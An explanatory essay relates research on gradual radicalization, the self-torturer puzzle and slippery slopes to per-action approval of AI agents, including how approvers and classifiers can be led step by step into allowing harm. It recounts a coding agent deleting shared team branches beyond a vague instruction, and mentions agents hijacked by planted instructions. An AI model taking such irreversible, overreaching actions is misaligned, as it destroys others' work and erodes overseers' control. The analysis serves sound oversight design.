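# Gradual Radicalization and the Step-by-Step Approval of AI Actions

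## Step-by-step approval and why radicalization bears on it

Step-by-step approval is a way of overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which someone accepts or refuses each of its actions separately. Developers use it mostly with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Radicalization is the process by which people come to hold extreme views or take extreme action. People who have left cults and extremist groups often describe a path of small steps, each of which they sincerely accepted at the time. Whoever approves an agent's actions also judges small steps one at a time, so research on such paths may help explain where this oversight fails.

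### One task, twelve approvals

Suppose a software developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel copy of a project's code on which someone can work without disturbing the main copy. Some branches sit only on the developer's own computer, and others on a server that the whole team shares. The developer has set the agent to ask before every command. It makes twelve requests:

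1. List the branches on the developer's computer.
2. Show when someone last changed each one.
3. Check which of them the team has already merged into the main copy.
4. Delete five merged branches from the computer.
5. Delete two unmerged branches that nobody has touched for a year.
6. Fetch the list of branches on the shared server.
7. Show when someone last changed each of those.
8. Write a short script that picks out branches with names beginning "old" or "test".
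9. Run the script without deleting anything, to print the matches.
10. Delete one matching branch from the server, as a trial.
11. Widen the script to take in any branch with no change in six months.
12. Delete all 34 matching branches from the server.

The developer approves all twelve. Several of the 34 branches belonged to colleagues who had set the work aside and meant to come back to it.

The example is invented, but its ending follows a real case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the approval system in the company's coding agent. A user gave the same instruction, and the agent listed the shared branches, built a pattern to match their names and issued a delete command. Anthropic objected that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine.

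Each of the twelve requests reaches the developer as a permission prompt, a message requesting approval for one specific action. The developer is the approver, the person or system that accepts or refuses. The approver sees the text of a command, perhaps with a line about its purpose, and can usually answer yes, no, or yes to all commands of this kind from now on. At step 12 the prompt covers only whether to run this deletion. The larger question of whether the job extends to the shared server at all came up at step 6, when the agent asked to read a list, a request hardly anyone would refuse.

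With plan approval, by contrast, the approver accepts or refuses a whole course of action before any of it begins. A plan for this task would have had to mention deleting branches from the server, and the developer could have objected to that before anything ran. Users seem to treat the two kinds of request differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

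The approver doesn't have to be a person. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default replaced most prompts to the user with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the riskier actions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts resume. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands, but each of its decisions still covers one action.

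In all these cases, the approval comes before the action runs, and a refusal stops it. Developers also use approval as a training signal. A person or a model marks an action the AI has already taken, often in a practice task, as good or bad, and the training procedure adjusts the AI to take actions like the approved ones more often. If an approver mistakenly allows an action at a permission prompt, the harm is whatever that action breaks. A mistaken approval during training may break nothing immediately, but it can change how the AI behaves in later tasks that the approver never sees.

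### Radicalization, "cults" and high-control groups

Researchers do not agree on what radicalization is. Malthaner (2017) points out in *Radicalization*, a review of the field, that "radical" is defined relative to what is considered moderate or normal, which has changed considerably over time. The process may be a change in beliefs or behaviour, in a person or a whole movement. Early researchers of the protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s used the word mainly for groups that turned to violence during conflict with their opponents. After attacks by young men who had grown up in Europe, it came to mean mostly an individual's gradual adoption of extremist ideas.

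In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) argue for separating opinion from action, and they describe each as a pyramid. From bottom to top, the opinion pyramid consists of people who do not care about a cause, those who sympathize with it, those who justify violence for it, and those who feel a personal duty to commit violence. The action pyramid consists of people who do nothing, legal activists, people who break the law, and terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels when moving up or down either pyramid.

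McCauley and Moskalenko use separate pyramids for radical opinion and radical action because so few people are near the top of both. In polls, at least five per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had taken part in jihadist action. Other people take part without holding the ideas. Some do so for love of a friend or for status, and others through a series of progressively more radical acts, which McCauley and Moskalenko call a slippery slope. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) still keeps the two pyramids separate.

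The difference between escalating actions and escalating beliefs also matters for AI oversight. A developer who allows the deletion of 34 shared branches has probably not come to believe that deleting colleagues' work is fine. The developer may hold the same opinions as that morning and simply be permitting more. Evidence about how people's actions escalate therefore applies more directly to approvers than evidence about how their beliefs do.

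Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, recalls that sociologists of religion once used "cult" as a neutral technical term, alongside "church", "sect" and "denomination". In ordinary speech it now suggests a dangerous pseudo-religion that brainwashes and exploits its recruits. Barker objects to this usage because researchers cannot find out whether a movement abuses its members if they define it as abusive from the start. Since the 1970s many scholars have preferred "new religious movement", which Barker defines as a religion whose members are predominantly first-generation, meaning converts rather than the children of members. This definition is clear, but it includes many harmless groups and excludes secular ones.

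The word "cult" is still disputed. In *The C Word*, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) find no scholarly consensus on its meaning and want researchers to avoid it, though they accept its value to survivors who need it to describe what happened to them. The International Cultic Studies Association (2015) defends the term, arguing that "child abuse" and "learning disabled" are also fuzzy, yet most people use them precisely enough.

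Legislators have run into the same problem. In 2025 the parliament of Victoria, Australia, opened an inquiry into "cults and organised fringe groups". Its final report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (Parliament of Victoria, 2026), advised against defining "cult" in law and used the term "coercive high-control groups" instead. It proposed three tests for telling a safe group from a coercive one: whether people join voluntarily and with an informed understanding of the group, whether they can voice doubt without punishment, and whether they can leave without losing family, money or safety. In a hostile opinion piece, *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, Doherty (2026) calls the new category the old cult stereotype under another name.

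Doherty is partly right. The inquiry treats deception and gradual escalation as part of what distinguishes coercive groups, so it would be circular to then conclude that such groups recruit gradually. A narrower definition avoids this problem. A high-control group is an organization, religious or secular, that regulates much of its members' time, relationships, information and choices. This definition leaves open how people came to join and whether the control harmed them.

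### What the comparison claims

The Victorian committee wrote that in recruitment "no single step appears extreme in isolation". It concluded that the law should assess the whole pattern of conduct, because a dress code, a demand for money or a restriction on movement is not necessarily coercive on its own. Someone approving an AI agent's commands has a similar difficulty, because each prompt shows one step separately from the rest.

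Stepwise escalation is a series of demands or acts, each only somewhat more extreme than the one before. Endorsement is a person's sincere acceptance of a step when they take it. The comparison between radicalization and AI approval has two versions, which differ in who corresponds to the recruit.

| | High-control group | Approver as recruit | AI as recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change | The recruit | The person or system that approves | The AI in training |
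| What arrives step by step | The group's demands | The agent's requests | Approvals of the AI's own actions |
| What a yes does | Commits the recruit to an act | Lets the agent act | Makes similar actions more likely |
| What may drift | What the recruit does or believes | What the approver allows | What the AI tends to do |

The main version of the analogy treats the approver as the recruit, and the fit is far from perfect. A recruit acts in person and may give up savings, friends or a career. The developer in the example gives up a few seconds per prompt, can close the program at any time, and has no community praising each approval. Explanations of escalation based on isolation or the fear of losing friends will therefore apply poorly, or only to special cases such as an employee under pressure from a team. Explanations based on habit, consistency with one's earlier answers, or comparing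 each step only with the last are more likely to apply.

The version of the analogy that treats the AI as the recruit has a different weakness. A person endorses a step by accepting it, but training can change a model without the model accepting anything. The two processes are still similar because both consist of small approved changes, with nobody judging the distance between the first and the last.

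Neither version assumes that the AI has bad intentions. The agent that deleted the branches was trying to help, as far as anyone can tell. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and pursue the user's goal further than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource is private. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a file or web page. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing.

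Human radicalization can be planned or unplanned. The Victorian committee describes gradual recruitment as a deliberate strategy. But Malthaner also reports the sociologist Donatella della Porta's work on leftist movements in Italy and Germany, where violence grew out of repeated clashes with the police and replaced people's original aims. Because nobody has to plan that kind of escalation, it is the closer parallel to an overeager agent and a busy user.

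### The kinds of evidence

Former members supply most of what the public knows about high-control groups. They know things that no outsider can see, and Thomas and Graham-Hyde think that scholars have paid them too little attention. But they tell the story knowing how it ended, and a step that felt like nothing at the time can look like a trap afterwards. They also choose to come forward. The Victorian inquiry received 291 submissions and 317 responses to its questionnaire, in a state of some seven million people. Someone who went to one meeting, found it dull and never returned has little reason to write to a parliament. Doherty calls the questionnaire methodologically unsound, and although he is a partisan who opposed the inquiry throughout, he is right that such a sample cannot show how common anything is. (He also accepts that some of the claims of abuse have substance.)

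The inquiry has a further problem as evidence that entry is gradual. Its opening guidance note, Parliament of Victoria's *Recruitment methods and impacts of cults and ‘organised fringe groups’* (2025), listed small commitments followed by larger ones as a known recruitment method, and witnesses could read it before they wrote to the inquiry. Fifteen months later the committee found that recruitment is gradual. The finding may well be true, but the evidence for it is not independent of the expectation set out in the note.

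Interviews with current members avoid hindsight bias but have a bias of their own. Barker observes that members want to show that their movement holds the truth and will keep quiet about whatever might embarrass it. Organized opponents favor the embarrassing material, and journalists favor whatever is shocking. An insider's account and an outsider's can both be honest, yet each can leave out most of what the other contains.

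Studies that follow people from first contact are the best remedy, because they count those who said no. *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions*, in The Conversation, recounts Barker's research on the Unification Church, a movement that the press accused of brainwashing. She found that very few of the people it tried to recruit joined, which interviews with members alone could not have shown. But such studies are slow, and a result from one movement in one decade may not hold for another. The work can also draw the researcher into the dispute. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, describes how her research made her a player in the "cult wars", in which rival groups competed over whose account would prevail.

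Researchers who study political violence often build datasets from court records and news reports, which cover people who would never agree to an interview. But most of these datasets start from known terrorists and look backward for what they had in common. McCauley and Moskalenko give the example of a study of 117 "homegrown" jihadists whose strongest shared trait was political grievance against the West. Many peaceful Muslims may share that grievance, so without a comparison group it explains little. McCauley and Moskalenko note that comparisons with non-violent radicals are rare, and describe one by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, which compared 58 terrorists with 28 radicals who had not turned to violence. The researchers drew the terrorists' profiles from court and press records but interviewed 20 of the 28 radicals in depth, so some of the differences between the groups could come from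 the difference in sources.

Unlike the evidence above, laboratory experiments can test whether gradualness itself makes a difference, because the experimenter can assign people at random to a gradual or an abrupt series of requests. But they are less realistic. Sessions last minutes or hours, the stakes are small, and participants know that someone is studying them. Anthropic's own experiment on permission prompts, with 1,053 paid testers, is much closer to the case of the developer and the branches than any study of recruits is, but it shares these limits. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the code they worked on was not their own. In addition, when other researchers repeated some of the most famous experiments on small steps, they got different results.

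## How a series of approved steps can end where the approver would have refused to go

In the hypothetical branch cleanup, the developer approved something at step 12 that they would have refused at step 1. This can happen for three reasons. The harm may come from the combination of steps. The approver's reference point (the standard they compare the next step with) may move. Or the approver's own values or interests may change. In each case an onlooker would see someone who keeps saying yes, but the remedies differ.

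### Combined harm, a moving standard and a changed approver

Suppose a woman talks to a stranger at her gym. One week she mentions which house she lives in. Later she says she will be away for the first half of August, and later still that she keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. Each remark is harmless alone, but someone who has heard all three could burgle the house. Her standards never changed and every remark met them, so sticking to them would not have helped. She needed to remember what she had already said and judge the remarks together.

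Rules can fail in the same way. A local violation is visible in a single action, while a cumulative violation is visible only when that action is considered together with earlier ones. If a company requires a second signature on purchases above $1,000, a $1,600 purchase without one is a local violation. Splitting it into four $400 purchases from the same supplier to avoid the signature is a cumulative violation, even though each invoice is in order. In the branch cleanup, the deletion at step 12 reached colleagues' paused work because the agent had widened its script at step 11. An approver who looked only at the last command could easily miss that.

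A different problem arises when the approver's reference point moves. A shop assistant due at nine arrives five minutes late, and the manager lets it pass. The next month it is ten minutes, then fifteen, and by spring it is forty. The manager would still say that staff should start at nine, but has been comparing each arrival with the last one. The remedy is to write down the original standard and measure each new case against it.

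Suppose a man lends a friend $200 to start a café, then puts in $2,000 for a share of the business, and then considers lending $20,000. He would have refused that last loan at the outset, but he is now a part-owner who needs the café to survive, and his old caution seems timid to him. He can read a full record of what he has paid and a note of his original limit, and still approve the loan. Any check has to come from outside his present judgement, either from a limit he bound himself to before he had a stake or from someone who has no stake.

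Showing people the start and the end side by side helps tell these cases apart. The woman had no idea what she had given away, the manager is embarrassed, and the café investor sees nothing wrong.

### A model of the moving reference point

The outcome depends heavily on what the approver compares each request with, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates. A single scale measures how far an action goes beyond the original instruction, which is at 0. Each request goes a distance *s* further than the last. The approver accepts a request if it is within a tolerance *T* of the reference point, then moves the reference point a fraction *k* of the way to the accepted action. The approver always compares requests with the original instruction if *k* = 0, and only with the last approved step if *k* = 1.

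The first gap is *s*. After the approver accepts a request with gap *g*, the reference point closes *kg* of it and the next request adds *s*, so the next gap is (1 − *k*)*g* + *s*. For any *k* above 0, the gap tends to the value that reproduces itself under this rule, which is *s*/*k*. It never rises above that value, so the approver never refuses if *s*/*k* is at most *T*. With *T* = 3 and *s* = 2, the gaps are:

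| *k* | First request | Second request | Third request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | – | Refuses the second request |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Refuses the third request |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Never refuses |

The approver with *k* = 0.5 does stop, but only after approving the second request. That request is at a distance of 4 from the original instruction, and they would have refused it if it had come first.

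Smaller steps make this worse. If *s* falls from 2 to 1.5, the approver with *k* = 0.5 never refuses a step, because the gap approaches 3 but never exceeds it. The approver with *k* = 0 never accepts anything more than 3 from the instruction, however small the steps are. Being stricter about each step may not help either. With *k* = 1 and *s* = 2, cutting the tolerance from 3 to 2 changes nothing.

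The model leaves out a lot, including harm from combined steps and the fact that real actions differ in more than one way. Experiments on gradually growing misconduct test whether people's reference points really move like this.

### Quinn's self-torturer

The model treats a moving reference point as a habit. But comparing each step with the last can also look perfectly rational. The philosopher Warren Quinn made that case in a thought experiment, which Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, built from ordinary preferences. Its premises are:

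1. A man permanently wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000.
2. Each week he may stay at his present setting or advance by one. He can never go back. Each advance earns him $10,000.
3. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, which feels the same and pays more.
4. He can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device off.
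5. He knows all of this from the start, and each week he may try out different settings before he decides.

Premise 3 implies that he should advance every week, but premise 4 implies that he should not end up at 1,000. His preferences are circular, since he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Nobody deceives him, and his tastes never change. Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position, and Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples: one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette, one more idle moment.

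Defenders of standard rational choice theory, which tells people to choose whatever has the highest expected value for them, reject premise 3. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine the man describing his pain many times at each setting. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one up 4% of the time. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point $10,000 will no longer make up for it.

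Tenenbaum and Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that this reply does not cover risks. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade-off is then identical every time, so the standard theory permits a smoker with stable preferences only to smoke every cigarette on offer or to smoke none. Yet someone who smokes a few and then quits seems rational. So do parents who leave a child out of the car seat for one short trip but would never accept the risk of doing so every time.

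Elson defends the standard theory differently in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. In the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but taking away enough of them must. Most philosophers conclude that "one grain never matters" is false, although it is vague which grain does. Elson thinks that some turn of the dial is likewise not worth the money, although it is vague which. This seems right at least for approvals, where a developer who cannot say which of twelve requests went too far should not conclude that none did.

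Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Erik Carlson proposed stopping at the highest setting that is preferable to every lower one. If the man cannot make such fine comparisons, he can compare settings 50 apart, where the differences are plain. But when he reaches the stopping point, he still has a reason to continue, because one more turn would feel the same and pay $10,000. Andreou (2020) points out in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* that the prevailing theory of rationality forbids people to pass up something they would prefer, all things considered. Michael Bratman replies that the man can foresee regretting it if he abandons the plan, since the plan is his best chance of avoiding the slide.

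Another weakness of the planning answer is that many people never make a plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, imagines a man who assumes he will stop in time and ends up in agony at setting 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, even though he broke no plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the mistake in the series as a whole. They call a tolerably pain-free life a vague project. To achieve it, the man must refuse the money at some point, but not at any particular point. Each turn of the dial can therefore be rational even though the whole series is not. In a variant they add, the man has amnesia. Each week he has forgotten the earlier turns, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He too ends up in agony, but he has done nothing irrational. An approver who sees each prompt without any history is in much the same position, and the fault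 then lies with whoever designed the prompts.

White accepts that the series matters but finds this account too vague to guide any one decision. Under his rule, the man may advance only if that step could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. The mistake, in his words, is to judge each setting against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". In the model above, that mistake is setting *k* = 1, and White's rule restores the comparison with 0. His rule suits approvers better than the planning answer because most permission prompts come without a plan. At step 12 the developer could have asked, "Would I have agreed this morning to a plan that included this?"

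### Gandhi's pills and limits fixed in advance

White's question works only while the person answering it still has their original values. In Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

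The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But after five pills he is only 95% as reluctant to kill and cares a little less about pacifism, so he would be comfortable dropping to 90%, and from there to 85%. If every version of Gandhi tolerates a further five-point drop, he ends up killing everyone in sight and, unlike the self-torturer, will not want to undo the change.

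Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but he would also be turning down a million dollars for almost no change. Alexander suggests fixing a limit in advance, such as an oath to take only five pills. If Gandhi doubts his own oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. This way, Gandhi chooses the limit while he still has the values at stake, and the threat to his possessions gives him a reason to stop later, when he no longer shares those values.

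A fixed limit also helps people whose values are stable but whose willpower wavers. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night when he has work the next day. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, then at midnight he must choose between stopping and giving up the only limit he is likely to respect. For this to work, the limit must stand out from nearby times, as midnight does from 12:10. Alexander borrows the term "Schelling point" for this kind of limit.

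The position of the limit can still be somewhat arbitrary, since a sixth pill might have done no harm. In *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make*, Elson (2026) accepts that a target for global warming could have been a bit higher or lower, but says governments should keep to it anyway, because judging each policy in isolation repeats the self-torturer's mistake.

### How one decision changes the next

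Gandhi's pills change the person choosing, but a step can also change the circumstances of the next choice while leaving the person the same. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh studied how this happens in politics and law. He counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision A that someone might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision B that the same person opposes. A sensible line between A and B prevents this only if the people who decide later actually draw it.

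The clearest example in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* is a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all such cameras. Another 20% want cameras, but only if the police soon wipe the tapes and use no face recognition. The remaining 60% would like cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. In each of the last two groups, 30% object to the cost. A proposal for the full system would therefore win only 42% of the vote, but the modest version wins 56%, and the cameras go up. A few years later someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. With the objection to cost gone, the proposal passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

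Volokh made up these figures, so they show only that such a slide is possible. Still, the mechanism applies readily to agents. At step 8 of the branch cleanup, the developer approved a script that deleted nothing itself but made it possible to delete 34 shared branches with one command instead of finding them one at a time. Volokh suggests asking of any decision what information, tools, experience and legal power it gives the government, and what those would make easier later. An approver can ask nearly the same questions about an agent's request, with access rights in place of legal power.

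Sometimes a halfway position is unstable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), part of a serialization of the article on a law professors' blog, uses the example of a marijuana ban. Some people would most like the drug to stay legal but, once it is banned, would rather see the ban harshly enforced than ignored. People may also continue a half-finished job because stopping midway would be worse than either finishing or never starting. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes rules that require careful judgement in every case, which people may replace with simpler ones because they are too much work to apply. For example, a developer may intend to check every deletion but select "yes to all commands of this kind" after the ninth prompt.

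People with limited time also ignore small changes or leave them to experts, so they may never consider the combined effect. They tend to assume that an existing rule must have a good justification, and then extend that justification to new cases. An earlier step can also make a later one seem moderate. In one experiment Volokh describes, half of the participants who compared a low-end camera with a mid-level one thought the mid-level camera was the better deal. Participants who also saw a high-end model preferred the mid-level camera to the low-end one by more than two and a half to one.

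Volokh does not conclude that people should refuse every first step. He lists six routes by which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two of them fairly plausible, both of which work by making confiscation easier to carry out. He also notes that some mechanisms make the feared outcome less likely. Refusing a useful first step for fear of a later one is also a loss, which a firm barrier against the later step can prevent. People who trust a constitutional right to stop a total gun ban can vote for registration on its merits. Similarly, Gandhi can safely take the first five pills only because of his oath.

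### When the later self is right

A limit fixed in advance protects the standards the approver started with, including the mistaken ones. Volokh gives the example of Vermont, whose legislature repealed a law against oral sex in 1977, banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in 1992 and removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples in 1996. The state's supreme court then cited these steps when it ruled that same-sex couples must receive the legal benefits of marriage. People had called it "arrant nonsense" that a law on hate crimes could lead to gay marriage. Volokh thinks the prediction was sound, and adds that many people consider the result good. Some legislators who supported the early steps would probably have refused the last one, but that alone does not show that anything went wrong.

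Gradual learning and gradual corruption can feel the same to the person changing, since both end in sincere endorsement. But someone who is learning responds to evidence or arguments, and would have changed their view in the other direction if the evidence had supported that. Gandhi's pill would make him comfortable with killing whether killing were right or wrong, so his comfort isn't evidence that killing is right. A developer who extends a cleanup to the shared server after finding that every branch there has a backup has learned something relevant, but one who extends it because the last ten approvals caused no trouble may only have got used to saying yes.

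People can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. Volokh describes voters who see crime fall after a new law, credit the law when the cause was a change in the population, and then support a harsher one. Ten approval prompts without trouble are some evidence that an agent is reliable, but not evidence about problems that take longer to appear. If the agent deleted a colleague's branch, for example, the colleague may not look for it for months.

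The self-torturer at 0 and at 1,000 would agree that 1,000 is terrible, so there is little need to choose between his earlier and later verdicts. The two Gandhis disagree, so we have to decide whose verdict counts. White's rule favours the earlier standpoint unless circumstances have changed in ways the person could not reasonably have foreseen. Quinn held that a reasonable strategy still binds if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including those about preferences. Gandhi knows what the pills do, so both would hold him to five. But people often cannot foresee how a group or a habit will change them. A recruit to a high-control group who never expected to stop caring about old friends would no longer be bound by the earlier standard, even though it should have guarded against that change.

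Consistency doesn't settle the matter either. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), a philosophy paper on whether advanced AI systems would protect their goals, argues that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the necessary means to any goal the agent has. If so, a Gandhi at 95% makes no mistake about means when he drops the original's pacifism. Any mistake must lie in his reasons for the new goal. The later self may know more, so it deserves a hearing, but it should be able to explain what it learned in terms the earlier self would have accepted as relevant.

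An approver can make that easier by changing the standard openly. If the developer decides at step 6 that the job now includes the shared server, and says why, a colleague can challenge the reason, but if the developer merely fails to object to a request to read a list, there is no decision to examine. The work on those branches also belonged to the colleagues, so the developer had no right to give it away, even if they would have agreed to do so both at the start and at the end.

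## How gradual the path into extremism is

The thought experiments of the self-torturer and Gandhi's pills show that small steps could lead someone to an end they would have refused at the start. Whether people become violent extremists this way is an empirical question. People can join a terrorist group slowly without going through stages in a fixed order, and they can go through stages in order without each stage causing the next. Researchers have often used evidence that supports only one of these claims (gradualness, order or causation) to argue for another.

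### Moghaddam's staircase

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam published the best-known stage model in 2005. He compared the route to terrorism to a staircase in a building with a ground floor and five upper floors, where fewer people reach each floor than the one below. King and Taylor (2011), in *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists*, set out the floors roughly as follows:

| Floor | What people there think or do | Who goes further |
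|---|---|---|
| Ground | Compare their group with others and feel that it is worse off than it should be | Those who want to fight the unfairness |
| First | Look for ways to improve the group's position | Those who see no fair procedures and no chance of rising in society |
| Second | Blame an outside enemy, mainly the United States, instead of the real causes | Those who start to consider radical options |
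| Third | Come to see terrorism as morally justified, in the company of like-minded people | Those who join a terrorist group |
| Fourth | Take a role in the group, such as fundraiser or bomb-maker, and divide the world into good and evil | Those willing to carry out an attack |
| Fifth | Attack, under pressure to obey and conform | – |

Nobody has to climb higher, and someone on the first floor who thinks the political system gives them a fair hearing will probably stay there. Most of the climb is a change in how people think. They do not join a terrorist group until the fourth floor, when they already believe that terrorism is right.

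In a psychology thesis, *Terrorisme*, Ragnhild Lygre (2009) tested the staircase model against the research literature. For each floor, she looked for evidence that the psychological theory behind it holds in general and for evidence connecting that theory to terrorism. She also looked for studies of the move from each floor to the next. Most of the theories had good general support, but little of it concerned terrorists, and she found no empirical support for the moves between floors. For example, psychologists know that people sometimes take out their anger on the wrong target, but nobody had shown that this misplaced anger leads some of them to justify terrorism, as the model requires. Lygre concluded that a staircase might be the wrong metaphor. A journal review by Lygre, Eid and colleagues (2011), *Terrorism as a process*, followed.

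Other stage models have different stages. King and Taylor compared Moghaddam's with four more, none of which referred to the others. The psychologist Randy Borum's begins with deprivation and goes on to resentment, blame and demonizing the enemy. In the New York Police Department's version, a young man turns to religion after a personal crisis and takes up radical ideas later. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman describes four interacting factors, in no set order: moral outrage, a way of interpreting the world, personal experience and a network of contacts. If radicalization followed one fixed sequence, researchers working separately should have described much the same stages. King and Taylor also noted that little data existed on the psychology of people who radicalize.

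De Coensel (2018), in *Processual Models of Radicalization into Terrorism*, combined these five models with 23 further studies into a funnel of eight phases. She did not assess the quality of the 23 studies, so the funnel is better evidence of what researchers have proposed than of what recruits do. She also found scholars moving away from fixed sequences. Many agree that radicalization is a process with recognizable stages but disagree about the transitions between them. Some allow people to skip stages or go through several at once, and some reasonably ask whether these are then still stages.

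### Twelve mechanisms and one slippery slope

*Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) replaced the single route with twelve mechanisms. Four act on individuals: personal suffering, anger on behalf of a group, the slippery slope, and love for someone who already belongs. Five act on groups: discussion among like-minded people makes their average opinion more extreme, isolation and danger bind members together, and groups escalate when they compete with rivals, when they compete with the state, or when their members compete with each other. Three act on the wider public: attacks by an outside enemy, hatred, and martyrs.

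The list has changed a little since then. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) includes "unfreezing", in which someone loses their social ties and becomes open to new friends and ideas, and it retains the slippery slope. The slippery slope has the closest parallel in AI oversight, since a developer approving commands is not defending a threatened group or following a lover into an underground movement.

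McCauley and Moskalenko, in *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization*, describe the path into extremism as a series of tasks. A new recruit carries unimportant messages or keeps lookout. Later the recruit delivers a weapon, then drives a senior member to a meeting, and eventually uses a gun or bomb. The early tasks involve little risk or harm, and each new one is only slightly worse than the last.

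McCauley and Moskalenko attribute the effect to self-justification. People like to think well of themselves, so after doing something dubious they look for ways to justify it. Those justifications usually cover the next, slightly worse act as well, and refusing it would mean admitting that something was wrong with the last one. They compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks rose by 15 volts at a time. As the acts become more extreme, so do the justifications. This reverses Moghaddam's order, because the recruit acts first and comes to believe afterwards.

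Self-justification also differs from the moving reference point in the earlier model, in which the approver forgets the original standard. A person who is justifying themselves has a motive to defend the last step, and might do so even with the original standard in front of them.

McCauley and Moskalenko's book *Friction* pairs a case from Tsarist Russia with a modern one. As a student in Moscow in the 1870s, Adrian Michailov joined radical circles and then the movement of young people who went to live among the peasants and spread socialist ideas. The peasants were mostly unmoved and the police made mass arrests, but Michailov stayed in the movement as parts of it turned to violence. In August 1878 he drove the getaway carriage for the killers of General Mezentsev, the head of the Tsar's political police. Driving was an intermediate task on the path into extremism, and by then Michailov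 knew what it was for.

Omar Hammami grew up in Alabama with a Baptist mother and a Syrian Muslim father, and his high-school classmates elected him class president. In his teens he took up a strict form of Islam whose teachers told followers to keep out of politics. He dropped out of university and moved to Toronto, where he followed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and decided that Muslims had a duty to fight. He moved to Egypt in 2005, went on to Somalia in late 2006, joined the militant group al-Shabaab, and later appeared in its recruitment videos. Al-Shabaab fighters killed him in 2013, after he fell out with the group's leaders.

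Both men radicalized over years and passed through milder stages, but self-justification is only one possible reason. Hammami's beliefs seem to have changed along with his actions, or ahead of them. Each of his moves also made the next one logistically easier, since someone living in Egypt can reach a Somali militia more easily than a student in Alabama can. Michailov lived at a time when the state severely punished peaceful agitation, which is another of the twelve mechanisms.

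The same problem affects the testimony. An Italian militant told della Porta that nobody made a cold-blooded choice to become a terrorist, and that it was "a step-by-step evolution" which passed through his relationship with a man called Guido and with the people he worked with. McCauley and Moskalenko quote him as a vivid example of gradual radicalization, but his account could equally well be an example of radicalization through love.

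Terrorist groups also have their own reason to go slowly. A recruit may be a police informer, and small jobs let the group test him at little risk. Even a man who was ready to kill on his first day would therefore spend months carrying messages. An outsider would think he had been radicalized step by step, although carrying messages had not made him any more willing to kill.

Some people move into extremism quickly. Wafa Idriss, the first Palestinian woman to carry out a suicide bombing, seems to have done so within two weeks of deciding to. McCauley and Moskalenko think such cases attract attention because they are rare, though they say they have not examined the question systematically. They also accept that suicide bombers are a general exception to the rule that new recruits do not get lethal tasks.

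### Two pyramids, with no stairs in either

The 2008 article placed terrorists at the top of a single pyramid, with beliefs, feelings and behaviour all becoming more radical towards the top. McCauley says in *Interview with Prof. Clark McCauley* (2025) that he has since changed his mind. He now uses the two pyramids described earlier, and says neither is a staircase because people can skip levels. He thinks no two terrorists follow the same path, because the number and order of mechanisms vary from person to person.

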